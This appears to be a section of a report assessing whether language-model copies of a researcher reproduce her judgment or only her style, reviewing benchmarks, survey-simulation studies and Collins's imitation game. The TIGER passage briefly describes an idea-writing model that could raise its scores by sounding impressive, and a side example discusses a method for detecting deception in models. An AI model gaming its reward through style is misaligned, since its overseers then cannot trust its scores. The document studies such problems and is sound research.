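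The colleagues should also try pairs in which both versions keep her usual style, with the same few minutes for each as in the real test. They may notice a wrong recommendation in plain prose but miss it when it sounds like her. If they can't find the planted errors under those conditions, then finding no errors in a copy's work is no reason to think it makes none.

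## How close are the test questions to what the person already wrote?

If a person has already published the right recommendation, a copy that repeats it reveals little about its own judgment, even to judges who can reliably spot a wrong one. The Dennett study has this problem. *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* explains that the researchers designed their ten questions to address themes from across his corpus, including consciousness, free will and God. The copy had also trained on many examples of Dennett answering questions about his own work, because 254 of the 1,828 segments of training text came from published interviews. The researchers then prompted it in the form of an interview.

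The researchers wanted to test whether a model could write paragraphs that experts would mistake for a philosopher's, and these questions suited that aim. But the answers are weak evidence of what the model would say about a subject Dennett never discussed.

The researchers found few copied strings of six or more words, but the results for five-word strings are less reassuring. The copy's 3,240 words contained 124 different five-word strings that also appear in the corpus, or about 38 per thousand words. Dennett's own answers contained 18 in 745 words, or about 24 per thousand. The copy thus used his stock phrases more than he did, and the researchers suggest that it may be a "supernormal" Dennett in this respect.

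Even if string matching and a plagiarism checker found no copied wording, Dennett might already have published the same conclusion in different words.

### Recall, recombination and working it out

Suppose a colleague asks whether the safety researcher's method for detecting deception will still work after a developer retrains the model. If she has already answered this in print, the copy only has to recall her answer and rephrase it. If she has written in one paper that her method relies on the model hedging when it lies, and in another that retraining tends to remove hedging, the copy can combine the two points and conclude that the method will fail. If she has published neither point, the copy has to work out for itself what the method detects and what retraining might change.

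The copy can produce the same paragraph by any of the three routes, and the judges see only the paragraph. A pass on this question is therefore no evidence of which route the copy took.

One of the Dennett copy's answers on free will looks like plain recall. It describes *Freedom Evolves* as a book he is working on that will appear next year. The book came out in 2003, so the answer was about twenty years out of date, yet one expert still picked it as Dennett's. Most of the other answers are harder to classify. The copy's distinction between types of freedom could have come directly from his books, from a combination of several of them, or from the many other philosophers in the base model's training data.

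Recombination is more than copying, because drawing a conclusion from two published premises takes some reasoning, and a lot of good research advice consists of doing this. A copy that did it well would be useful wherever the researcher's papers supply the premises. Her papers don't supply them for an off-corpus problem, so a copy that can only recombine will rely on the closest thing she wrote, even if it is irrelevant.

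### How copies that seem equal can differ

Two copies might do equally well on questions close to the corpus but give opposite advice on a new problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) studied a general form of this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure *underspecified* if it could produce many models that do equally well on new data similar to the training data. The usual test can't distinguish between these models, so arbitrary details of the training determine which one the developer gets.

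Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The forecasting model has two unknowns: β, the rate at which infected people pass on the disease, and D, the average number of days for which they remain infectious. Early on, when almost everyone can still catch the disease, infections grow exponentially at a rate of:

growth rate = β − 1/D

Early case counts reveal the difference between β and 1/D, but not β or D separately. Infections would grow at a rate of 0.2 per day if β were 1.2 and people stayed infectious for one day, or if β were 0.25 and they stayed infectious for 20 days. In a town of 100,000 people, the model's equations imply a peak of about 1,500 infected people in the first case and about 48,000 in the second. D'Amour and colleagues show two forecasts that fit the same early data identically but have peaks orders of magnitude apart. Which forecast the training produced depended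 on the starting value for D.

They found the same thing in real medical data. They built 1,000 formulas that predict eye pressure from a person's genes and differed only in which of several closely correlated genetic variants they used. The formulas were about equally accurate for British participants in a large health study, but their accuracy varied far more for participants classed as "non-British". A formula's rank in the first group barely predicted its rank in the second (correlation 0.135).

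If a model is trained to copy a researcher, many combinations of knowledge, habits and shortcuts would produce the right answers to questions close to what she has already written, and her judgment is only one of them. On a new problem, a large language model's general knowledge rules out foolish answers, but it doesn't determine which of two sensible experiments she would choose.

The laboratory could look for this problem without using any of her time. It could train several copies on the same corpus, changing only the random numbers used in training, and give them all the same off-corpus problems. If the copies disagree, her corpus has not determined the answer. If they agree, they could still all be wrong in the same way. For example, if her papers never mention what an experiment costs, every copy might ignore cost.

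Epidemiologists deal with the ambiguity by using other data, such as measurements of how the virus develops in patients, to help determine D. For a researcher, the equivalent would be a record of how she decides, such as her notes on projects she considered and turned down, but published papers contain little of this.

### A benchmark of 217 researchers

In March 2026, Gu and colleagues published a benchmark that directly tested how much a model's imitation of a researcher depends on having her papers on the same topic. They collected each researcher's first-author papers and took the background, motivation, approach and solution from the introductions. For the main experiments they used 100 of the 217 researchers, whose papers ten senior doctoral students had annotated by hand.

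A model received the problem from a paper on the researcher's most recent topic and had to propose an approach and a solution as that researcher would. The new topic could be very different from the earlier ones. In one case, the held-back paper was about whether a language model can teach a weaker one, while the earlier paper the model received as inspiration was about drawing logical inferences from sentences containing words such as "and" and "or".

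Gu and colleagues ran each model under five conditions. In the first, it received no past work, and in the second, it received randomly chosen papers by other authors. In the third, it received the researcher's own papers on earlier topics, which is the condition most like the laboratory's plan. In the fourth, it received her papers on the recent topic, except the one under test. In the fifth, Gu and colleagues leaked the answer by giving the model the real paper's motivation and core idea.

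Another language model, OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, then scored each proposal from 1 to 5 on five qualities: how it framed the problem, its preferences in technical trade-offs, its line of argument, its vocabulary, and whether it avoided methods the researcher had criticised. The table gives the average of the five scores for four of the models.

| What the model received | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 | Qwen-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
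|---|---|---|---|---|
| No past work | 4.18 | 3.81 | 3.52 | 3.09 |
| Other authors' papers | 4.10 | 3.63 | 3.36 | 2.88 |
| The researcher's earlier topics | 4.22 | 3.81 | 3.56 | 3.12 |
| The researcher's recent topic | 4.40 | 4.02 | 4.03 | 3.58 |
| The leaked answer | 4.50 | 4.17 | 4.17 | 3.71 |

Giving these models a researcher's earlier papers on other topics made almost no difference to how well they imitated her on a new one, raising the average score by at most 0.05 over giving them nothing. Papers on the same topic raised it by 0.21 to 0.51. The earlier papers closed 0 to 14 percent of the gap between the score with no past work and the score with the leaked answer, while the same-topic papers closed 59 to 79 percent. The models and researchers were the same in both cases, so the difference came from how close the supplied papers were to the question.

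Gu and colleagues are more positive about the earlier topics. They find that the researcher's own papers lead to better scores than other authors' papers do, and conclude that models can simulate a particular person's behaviour. But most of that gap exists because the other authors' papers lowered the scores. Those authors were also chosen at random, which makes them a weaker control than a rival in the researcher's own specialty.

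The earlier papers consistently helped with one quality, avoiding methods the researcher had criticised. That score rose in all 19 models that Gu and colleagues tested. One would expect recall to produce this improvement, since it requires knowing only her stated views. The scores for framing and argument, which are closer to judgment, rose in some models and stayed level or fell in others.

### What human readers saw

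Three senior doctoral students also read proposals from two of the larger models, one proposal per researcher in each condition, and sorted them into four categories. When the models had earlier topics to work from, the students judged that 51 percent of GPT-5.1's proposals merely imitated the researcher's past work, 9 percent were unrelated to her thinking, 38 percent were failed attempts at her way of thinking, and 2 percent transferred it successfully. They judged that none of the proposals from Alibaba's Qwen-3-235B transferred it successfully. When the models had papers on the recent topic, the success rates were 4 percent for GPT-5.1 and 1 percent for Qwen.

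These are counts out of a hundred, so the difference between 2 and 4 percent could easily be chance. The change in how the models failed is clearer. When it had papers only on earlier topics, GPT-5.1 imitated past work or missed the researcher's thinking in 60 percent of cases, compared with 29 percent when it had papers on the recent topic. Gu and colleagues describe the models as lazy when the material was distant, because they borrowed a specific technique or experimental setup from the old papers or ignored the papers. One would expect this from a copy that can only recall and recombine.

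The students often disagreed with one another. Their Fleiss' kappa was 0.43, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Gu and colleagues also did not report how the students would have rated the researchers' real proposals. If the students had seen a researcher's characteristic way of thinking in only 20 percent of her real proposals, a success rate of 2 percent would look less damning.

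### Training that improved the wording

Gu and colleagues also tried to improve two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-3-8B, by training them. In one method, they trained each model on papers by all the researchers together, with a short profile of the author attached to each example. This made the wording of the proposals more like that of the real papers. Llama's score on a standard measure of shared words rose from 22.1 to 28.0, and Qwen's rose from 23.1 to 27.2. But Qwen's scores fell on all five qualities, including a drop from 3.44 to 2.59 for the line of argument. Llama's fell on four and rose only for avoiding criticised methods.

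A tester who looked only at the wording would have called this training a success. Judges who go by how an answer sounds might make the same mistake, but Gu and colleagues did not run an indistinguishability test to check.

A second method trained a separate version of the model for each researcher, which the laboratory's copy would more closely resemble. This training raised the average score for the five qualities by only 0.03 for Qwen and 0.07 for Llama. However, each researcher had about 19 annotated papers, and the training used only extracts from the papers on earlier topics. The result is therefore weak evidence about a copy trained on the full text of forty papers and years of messages.

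A third method, which prompted Qwen to revise its proposal in several stages, scored much higher, with the average rising from 3.56 to 3.97. However, the final stage gave Qwen a profile of the researcher under the same five headings that GPT-5-nano used for scoring, and told it to add her keywords and remove anything she avoids. The score could have risen simply because Qwen followed this checklist.

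### How far to trust the benchmark

The scores depend heavily on the scoring model, GPT-5-nano. GPT-5.1's proposals averaged 4.18 even when it had no information about the researcher. On Gu and colleagues' scale, a 4 means the proposal captures the core of an individual's thinking, and a 3 means anyone in the field could have written it. Evidently GPT-5-nano gave high scores to good general proposals, or GPT-5.1 had already been trained on some of the papers. Only the differences between conditions are informative, and even these may exaggerate the benefit of same-topic papers, because the profiles used for scoring came partly from the held-back paper and a proposal could score well by resembling it.

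Introductions are also an indirect record of how anyone thinks. Authors write them after the work is finished, usually with co-authors and reviewers in mind, and leave out most of the ideas that failed. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that discussion, revision and the conventions of the field shape these texts. A researcher with two good ideas publishes the one she pursued, so a model that proposed the other would get a low score, although she might have been delighted with it.

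The strongest model in the benchmark was GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in 2025, and newer models may do better. But most of the improvement from stronger models in the benchmark didn't depend on the researcher's past work. From Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-5.1, the average score without her earlier papers rose by 1.09 points, while the benefit of adding them stayed at about 0.04. If that pattern continues, future copies will give better advice, but it won't be more specifically hers.

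### Can imitation transfer a skill?

An older experiment, which imitated a language model rather than a person, found the same dependence on what the training data covers. In 2022 and 2023 several groups trained small open models on answers from OpenAI's ChatGPT and reported that the imitations were nearly as good. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, trained their own imitations on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations. In blind comparisons, paid raters judged about 70 percent of the imitation answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better.

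The imitations had learned ChatGPT's style almost perfectly. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the best-trained imitation also used one 81 percent of the time, up from 13 percent before training. ChatGPT itself used a list again 83 percent of the time when asked the same question. But training on these conversations did not improve the models' factual knowledge, coding or problem solving. One imitation's answer to a machine learning question had the same introduction, list and summary as ChatGPT's but was completely wrong.

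Training on the right material worked much better. Gudibande and colleagues tested several versions of a model with 13 billion parameters on questions about facts found in Wikipedia:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Before imitation training | 20% |
| Trained on general ChatGPT conversations | 15% |
| Trained on about 6,000 ChatGPT answers to similar factual questions | 27% |
| ChatGPT | 31% |

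The targeted training closed most of the gap to ChatGPT with far less data. Imitation can therefore transfer an ability that the examples exercise. A test on similar questions would have made this copy look excellent without measuring how well it could code.

The comparison with a copied researcher is imperfect. Gudibande and colleagues attributed the failure to the weakness of their starting models, and expected that a developer with an equally capable model could easily mimic another model's behaviour. Anyone copying a researcher today starts with a far more capable model, which may already be able to do much of the reasoning and lack only the information about which choice she would make.

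Later training results also weaken the general claim that imitation transfers only style. In 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained small models on hundreds of thousands of examples produced with its reasoning model R1, most of them problems worked through step by step. These models became much better at competition mathematics, including problems they had not seen. When the examples contain the working as well as the answer, a model can learn methods that it can apply to new problems of the same kind.

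That result makes a better copy of a researcher more plausible, but her case differs from mathematics. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem, so the developer can discard bad working, and R1 can write as many solutions as the developer wants. The researcher has published forty papers that mostly present finished arguments. The copy also needs her particular preferences, whereas many people share skill at mathematics. Gu and colleagues included one of the small R1-trained models in their benchmark. Given a researcher's earlier topics, it averaged 3.20, compared with 3.23 for an ordinary model of similar size from the same family. Training in general reasoning gave no visible help in reasoning like a particular person, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two did not start from identical models.

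The most important experiment for the laboratory would be to record the researcher thinking aloud through a few hundred real decisions, including the options she rejects, and train a copy on the recordings. If the recordings made the copy agree with her more often on unfamiliar problems, that would be much better evidence of transferred judgment than any result from finished papers.

### Measuring a question's distance from the corpus

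Testers can measure how close their questions are to the corpus before any judge sees an answer. The quickest check is word overlap. Gudibande and colleagues dropped any test question that scored above 20 percent against a training example on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences. This removes near-duplicates, but it can miss questions that the person has already answered many times with different wording.

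Text embeddings compare subject matter instead of wording. A program converts each text into a long list of numbers, and texts about similar things get similar lists. Gu and colleagues used embeddings to confirm that each researcher's recent papers differed in subject from the earlier ones. But a question on a new subject may need only an argument the researcher has already made. If she has often warned that a detector may be responding to the length of an answer, she will probably give the same warning about a detector for a kind of model that didn't exist when she wrote. An embedding could place a question about the new detector far from her papers, even though they already contain the reasoning needed to answer it.

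A better but slower method is to have two people search the corpus, using a language model to help find passages. For each question, they would record whether the corpus contains the answer, only the premises from which it follows, only the answer to a closely analogous question, or none of these. They need to see the person's own answer as well as the question. For example, searchers who saw only the robot question from the Dennett study would have marked it as familiar, although Dennett's reply seemed to depart from his early work.

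The searchers can miss things, so the testers should also try removing material. If the copy works by looking up passages, they can take out the papers closest to a question and ask it again. If the answer is no longer the researcher's recommendation, the copy was relying on those papers. For a copy fine-tuned on the corpus, the testers would need to retrain it without those papers. An unchanged answer doesn't prove that either kind of copy reasoned independently, because the base model may have learned her views elsewhere, such as from articles about her work. A control copy that only finds the most relevant passage and rewrites it in her style would help. Any question on which this control gives her recommendation is too close to the corpus to test judgment.

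Once the questions have been graded, the testers should report the results separately for each distance from what the person already wrote. D'Amour and colleagues recommend this check, among others, for trained models in general. Suppose the copy makes the same recommendation as the researcher on 18 of 20 questions that her papers answer, but on only 4 of 10 that they don't. The overall agreement is 73 percent, but the laboratory should expect closer to 40 percent on the problems it has in mind, with a wide margin of error because the test included only ten questions of that kind.

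The judges' accuracy would be a misleading substitute for these agreement figures. Her colleagues know her views largely from her papers, so they have the least to go on when a question is about something her papers don't cover. Their accuracy could fall towards 50 percent as the questions get further from the corpus, even while the copy's recommendations move steadily away from hers.

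## Does a copy that sounds like the person choose like the person?

If a copy's recommendations can drift from the researcher's without her colleagues noticing, the laboratory needs a measure that doesn't rely on their judgment. It could give her and the copy the same options and count how often they choose the same one. Sounding like her wouldn't raise the copy's score, because the copy only has to pick an option. Several groups have tried this with large numbers of ordinary people, and a few have started to study researchers' choices.

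### Predicting a thousand people's survey answers

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, made language-model copies of 1,052 Americans. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each person about their life and views on society. To question a copy, the researchers put the person's whole interview transcript, about 6,500 words on average, into a language model's prompt and told the model to answer as that person. The people and their copies answered the same 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running US survey of backgrounds, behaviour and attitudes.

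The copies gave the person's answer 68.85 percent of the time. When the people retook the survey two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25 percent of the time. The usually quoted result, 85 percent, is the copies' figure divided by the people's, not the share of answers the copies got right. The division makes sense because people who change almost one answer in five within two weeks are not fully predictable.

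A person's own consistency isn't a strict upper limit, though. Suppose that whenever someone asks the researcher to choose between a small experiment and a large one, she picks the small one with probability p. The chance that she gives the same answer on two occasions is:

p² + (1 − p)²

Suppose a person picks the small experiment with probability 0.9 each time she is asked. She then agrees with herself 82 percent of the time. A copy that always picks the small experiment agrees with her 90 percent of the time, because only her answer varies at random. Dividing the copy's agreement rate by her self-agreement rate can therefore give a score above 100 percent, and a copy that scores exactly 100 percent may still be missing part of her judgment.

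The baseline for the 85 percent figure is 71 percent, the score on the same scale of a model given only the person's age, gender, race and political ideology. The interviews therefore closed about half of the gap between that baseline and the person's own consistency, which is good evidence that the copies captured something individual.

Park and colleagues then tested whether people's way of talking had contributed to the copies' accuracy. They had a model turn each transcript into bullet points that kept the facts and dropped the original language. Copies built from the bullet points scored 83 percent at predicting people's answers, almost as much as copies built from the full transcripts, even though friends could probably easily spot a copy made without any of the person's own sentences.

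A later version of the paper, which repeats the tests with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, reports how much of this was recall. The interviews stated the answer to about one question in ten and gave some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. For example, the model could infer that someone enrolled in school probably has no supervisor at work, which requires no knowledge of how that person makes decisions.

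### Choices with money at stake

The participants also played five economic games for real money. In one, the dictator game, a player decides how much of a sum to share with somebody else. These games are closer than a survey to what the laboratory cares about, because players act on their preferences and bear the cost.

The interviews didn't help the copies match people's choices here. In the later version of the paper, copies given interviews made choices that differed from the person's by 0.28 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.27 for copies given only demographic facts, 0.29 for copies given both interviews and survey answers, and 0.28 for predicting that everyone would make the average choice. A good copy could do better than predicting the average choice, because people's own choices differed by only 0.21 when they played again two weeks later.

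Park and colleagues suggest that an interview may show how people see themselves and which values they express, but not how they act on those values when there are incentives. A researcher's papers could have the same limitation. If she has written several times that her field needs more replications, a copy based on her papers would recommend them, but she may choose something new when she has a free year and a computing budget.

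### Nineteen new studies

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, got much less encouraging results, even on questions of opinion. They made a copy, or "digital twin", of each of 1,784 people by giving OpenAI's GPT-4.1 the person's earlier answers to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities, economic preferences and background. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as their attitude to algorithms in hiring or whether they would share a particular article.

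The researchers measured accuracy by how close each copy's answer was to the person's. On a scale from 1 to 7, a copy that is off by one point gets an accuracy of 0.833. They also calculated the correlation between people's answers and their copies' answers for each outcome. This shows, for example, whether the people who most favor hiring algorithms also have the copies with the most favorable answers.

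| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

The personal data raised accuracy by only 0.014 over a model given no information about the person, and by no detectable amount over one given the demographic facts. The correlation improved more, but at 0.197 it is still weak and accounts for about 4 percent of the variation between people.

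The copies mostly answered as the base model would have. On a scale from 0 to 1, their answers differed by 0.175 from those the base model gave without personal data and by 0.252 from those of the people they copied. On questions with a correct answer, the copies tended to get it right even when the person didn't. It would be wrong to credit a researcher with her copy's extra knowledge, even if her laboratory welcomed it.

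Switching models made little difference. Peng and colleagues tried GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a fine-tuned GPT-4.1, among others, but the highest correlation was 0.232. They also trained a conventional statistical model on the same personal data and up to 650 participants' answers to each new question, and its correlation stayed below 0.29. Much of the difficulty therefore lies in the data. Even 500 answers from a person leave most of their reaction to an unfamiliar question undetermined, and forty papers may do the same for a researcher's reaction to an unfamiliar problem.

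### How both results can hold

The two groups calculated correlations differently. Park's group compared each person with their copy across many questions, while Peng's compared many people with their copies on one question. Suppose two researchers score four project proposals out of ten, and both have a copy that gives the average of their scores.

| | Proposal A | Proposal B | Proposal C | Proposal D |
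|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Researcher 2 | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Either copy | 9 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

Across the four proposals, the copies' scores correlate at about 0.95 with Researcher 1's and 0.96 with Researcher 2's. The copies separate strong proposals from weak ones well, which both researchers do in much the same way. But the copies are identical, so they contain no information about how the researchers differ. Researcher 1 has no preference between A and B, while Researcher 2 strongly prefers A.

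Accuracy has a similar weakness, since a copy can be quite accurate by giving the answers that most people with the same background would give. Peng and colleagues report that in an earlier test, copies made from the same personal data were 72 percent accurate on questions held back from the original surveys. That is 88 percent of the people's own consistency, slightly higher than the score for copies made from interviews. So copies that scored as well as Park's on one set of questions gave answers only weakly related to their originals' answers on another.

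The later version of Park's paper uses one of the tests Peng's group devised. Copies given both interviews and survey answers matched the person's answers on 73 percent of survey questions and a generic copy's answers on 64 percent. Copies given only demographic facts matched the person's answers on 61 percent and the generic copy's on 75 percent. With enough of the right data, a current model can therefore answer survey questions more like a particular person than like a generic copy.

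The kind of question probably explains much of the remaining difference. The General Social Survey asks about jobs, religion and long-standing political issues, which people have often discussed in an interview or thought about before. Many of Peng's questions put people in situations that were new to them. The laboratory plans to use a copy on new research problems, so its case is more like Peng's.

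### Scoring style and opinion separately

It would be useful to measure both how the same copies sound and what they choose. Park's group compared recorded answers but, as *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out, did not have judges who knew the people evaluate the copies. Most of the indistinguishability tests recorded whether judges accepted an answer, but not whether the original person would have made the same choice.

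Du, Guo and colleagues (2025) tried to break imitation into parts in their benchmark, *TwinVoice*. A model reads someone's earlier messages and either picks that person's real reply to a new message from four options or writes a reply itself. Annotators labelled each item with the ability it mainly tests. Three abilities concern content (consistent opinions, memory and reasoning), and three concern expression (word choice, tone and sentence structure). On average, the models did best on word choice and consistent opinions and worst on tone and memory.

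These scores don't separate copying opinions from copying vocabulary, so they can't show that models do both about equally well. An item can test several abilities at once, and a model gets credit on an "opinion" item for picking the real reply, even if it recognised the reply by its wording. The paper also contradicts itself, listing consistent opinions among the models' strengths in its results section but concluding that the models consistently fail at opinion stability.

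### Do two researchers have different taste?

Research preferences are harder to study because the choices take expertise and time. In *TIGER*, Gu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had two doctoral researchers rate 2,000 research ideas each. Five language models had each written one idea for each of 400 real requests that people had submitted to an idea-generation service. The researchers rated every idea from −2 to 2 by how much they liked it, without knowing which model had written it.

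For each researcher, the team trained a model to predict that researcher's ratings, using 320 of the requests. On the other 80, they took pairs of ideas for the same request that the researcher had rated differently, and checked whether the model ranked them in the same order as the researcher. Guessing would be right half the time. The team did the same with three language models in the role of researcher, to check how well a model trained on one rater's taste predicted another's.

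| Whose ratings trained the model | Correct for Researcher 1 | Correct for Researcher 2 |
|---|---|---|
| The same researcher | 76.6% | 80.0% |
| The other researcher | 74.7% | 74.6% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra | 67.1% | 62.0% |
| Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 | 54.4% | 45.8% |

These models learned from the researchers' judgments of ideas, which ought to be much better material than their finished papers. They predicted the researchers' preferences well on new requests, but most of what they learned was not specific to either researcher. When predicting Researcher 1's preferences, a model trained on the other researcher beat guessing by 24.7 points, which is 93 percent of the 26.6-point improvement her own model achieved. For Researcher 2, the figure was 82 percent.

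The personal part therefore added 1.9 points for one researcher and 5.3 for the other. *TIGER* gives confidence intervals of about three points on either side for similar comparisons between the language models. If the uncertainty for the two researchers is about as large, the 1.9-point gap could easily be chance, while the 5.3-point gap probably isn't.

The two people shared more than the taste of any capable language model. Models trained on the ratings of Terra, Gemini and Haiku did much worse, and the one trained on Haiku's was below chance for Researcher 2. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the language models scored ideas on a list of criteria such as novelty and feasibility, and the models trained on their scores also received a literature review. Still, it suggests that human ratings are worth collecting, even if it matters less whose they are.

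Some of the shared taste may reflect which model wrote an idea rather than taste in research. The five models that wrote the ideas ranged from the small Qwen3-8B to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. If both researchers preferred ideas from the stronger models, a rating model could order many pairs correctly just by recognising which model wrote each idea, often from the wording alone.

The team tried to remove wording as a cue at a later stage, when they trained a small model to write ideas that the rating model would score highly. Before the rating model scored each idea, another model rewrote it in neutral language, removing promotional phrases and unjustified certainty while trying to keep the scientific content. Without this step, the idea-writing model could have raised its scores by sounding impressive. The team mentions no rewriting in their description of how the two researchers rated the original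 2,000 ideas, so the accuracy figures above may still reflect some preference for style.

The evidence that rewriting helped is also weak. When the team removed it from a version trained for Terra, Terra preferred the ideas from the full version in 45 of 76 comparisons, a split that would not be unusual if the two were equally good (p ≈ 0.14). Terra preferred the full version more often when the team removed the model of Terra's own taste (51 of 76), and most often when it removed a general check on quality (69 of 76).

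The two researchers also each compared ideas from the model trained on their own taste with ideas from GPT-4.1, a model from 2025. Researcher 1 preferred the trained model's ideas in 19 of 30 pairs, and Researcher 2 did so in 17 of 30. Neither result is distinguishable from a coin toss. More importantly, they did not compare ideas from their own model with ideas from the other person's model, which would have shown whether the personal part of the training made any difference to them.

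Two people are too few to show how typical this is. Researchers from rival schools might share far less, and a senior researcher with unusual views might be easier to tell apart from her peers than a doctoral student. The 77 and 80 percent figures would be easier to interpret if we knew how consistently each researcher rated the same ideas a second time. If Researcher 2 would put only 80 percent of the pairs in the same order a month later, a better model may have little left to learn.

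### Choosing the next project

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, tested how often models agree with a paper's authors about what to do next. They built 80 questions from 19 recent machine learning papers. Each question described a project's goal and results and offered two next steps, one that the project's authors had recommended and one from a similar paper. A language model had reworded all the options in a standard form, so that style would be less of a clue to the authors' choice.

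None of the eight models had any data about the authors, so the results show how well an ordinary model does before anyone tries to copy a person. The researchers asked each question twice, with the options in opposite orders, and counted a match only if the model picked the authors' direction both times. Guessing would produce a match 25 percent of the time, and the models matched between 45.0 and 67.5 percent of the time. If a copy of one of these authors matched 65 percent of her choices, that would therefore be no evidence that it had learned anything about her.

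Always picking the option whose text was more similar to the project description would have matched the authors' choice in 80 percent of the questions, more than any of the eight models did. A copy could therefore do well on a test like this by staying close to the topic, without weighing the two directions. People also found the choice difficult. In a small pilot, ten participants picked the authors' direction in 61 percent of 95 answers, though each participant saw the options in only one order.

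Most models that preferred the other direction kept preferring it when the instructions changed. Trehan and Chopra tried four changes, including asking the model to predict what the authors would choose. On average, between 67 and 80 percent of these preferences stayed the same after each change, and most of the others became inconsistent instead of switching to the authors' choice. So telling a model to think like a particular group of researchers, without giving it more information about them, did little to change its preference.

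The models also tended to disagree with the authors on the same questions. On 24 of the 80, at least four of the eight models consistently preferred the other direction. Several copies of the researcher could therefore agree because the models share preferences.

These questions have a weakness as a measure of choice. Authors often end a paper by listing work they think somebody should do, then do something else themselves. The benchmark records what the authors said about the future, so it tests their stated views. Their next few papers would better show what they chose.

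### Can a model's writing change without its taste?

Some evidence from short stories suggests that a model's writing and preferences can change separately, so a model trained on a researcher's papers could come to write like her without its preferences moving toward hers. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of small open models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, through the standard training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. At each stage, they had the model write stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family.

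The training made the models' writing more predictable. Each token of their stories was less surprising to a model from the other family than before, by 7 to 9 percent for OLMo-2 and about 24 percent for Zephyr. The models' preference for predictable stories barely increased, though it should have if the training had changed their taste in the same way. When they were asked which of two stories was better, the estimated shift towards the more predictable one was always under one percentage point. With only ten story prompts, the data can't rule out a shift of about five points for the pairs that differed most.

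The training did damage their judgment in another way. When Nik Khah and Bahreini asked which text was more *creative*, the trained models no longer reliably preferred a story to the same words in random order. One preferred the scrambled version 87 percent of the time, though this problem didn't show in the stories it wrote. A laboratory that plans to have a copy choose between proposals should therefore test it on that task, even if the copy's own proposals read well.

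This is only indirect evidence about copied researchers. The models had 7 billion parameters, nobody was trying to make them resemble a person, and a preference for predictable stories is one narrow kind of taste. But the result shows that training can change a model's writing a good deal while barely changing a related preference.

### How far do style, views and choices come apart?

Style is what most clearly differs from choice, since Park's bullet-point copies predicted people's survey answers almost as well without their wording. Stated views are more useful than style for predicting choices, but they become less useful the further the choice is from anything the person has discussed. Even an accurate reading of someone's writing can misrepresent them. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada and colleagues, 2026) describes a research assistant that infers a profile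 of its user from the user's papers. In tests with simulated users, a language model judged that 97 percent of the inferences in these profiles were consistent with the papers they cited. But 21 real users who looked at their own profiles found mistakes that this check had missed, such as treating something true of a few papers as true of all their work. A researcher who used large experiments in three papers may have done so because those three questions required them, and a copy could easily mistake this for a general preference.

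A copy can also match many of a researcher's choices without having her judgment, because competent researchers often agree. Suppose she and her peers would make the same choice in 80 cases out of 100, and the copy always makes the choice that is usual in the field. It would agree with her 80 percent of the time but fail to match her choice whenever she departs from her peers, and those cases may be why the laboratory wanted a copy of her in particular.

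Measuring the personal part directly takes a lot of her time. Suppose the laboratory trains one model on her ratings and another on a colleague's, and the two disagree on 15 percent of new pairs. If her model's advantage is 5.3 points, as it was for Researcher 2 in the *TIGER* study, the laboratory needs about 420 independent choices from her for an 80 percent chance of detecting it. If the advantage is 1.9 points, as it was for Researcher 1, it needs about 3,300.

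## Does passing as a researcher show an ability to do the research?

A person can pass as a researcher without being able to do the research. The sociologist Harry Collins did so in the mid-2000s, after about ten years of close contact with physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space that colliding stars produce. In *An ‘Imitation Game’ concerning gravitational wave physics* (2016), Collins admits that he could not do a calculation, contribute to a paper or help build the apparatus. But he had gone to almost every conference the physicists held and talked physics with them over coffee, lunch and dinner.

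### A sociologist among physicists

For the first test, a gravitational-wave physicist emailed seven technical questions to Collins and to another physicist in the field. The rules banned mathematical questions. Nine other specialists then read both sets of answers, knowing that Collins had written one set. Seven said they couldn't tell which was his, and the other two picked him as the physicist.

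None of the nine judges identified him, so he passed. But only two made a choice, and two wrong choices are too few to rule out that the judges would be right three times in four if forced to choose.

By 2015 Collins was going to about one meeting a year, and he wanted the later, more elaborate test to show how far his expertise had faded. A physicist at Cardiff University wrote eight new questions, such as how a tenfold increase in laser power would change a detector's sensitivity. Collins, three gravitational-wave physicists, three astronomers or astrophysicists from the same department, and two social scientists who knew his work all answered them. Markers read the answers in shuffled order and scored each answer from 1 ("does not know" the physics) to 4 ("knows" it), for a maximum total of 32.

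| Who answered | Marked by 4 gravitational-wave physicists | Marked by 2 social scientists who knew Collins's work | Marked by 2 other social scientists | Marked by Collins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravitational-wave physicists | 27 | 27 | 19 | 23 |
| Astronomers and astrophysicists | 19 | 23 | 17 | 13 |
| Social scientists | 17 | 20 | 19 | 11 |
| Collins | 25 | 27 | 20 | 28 |

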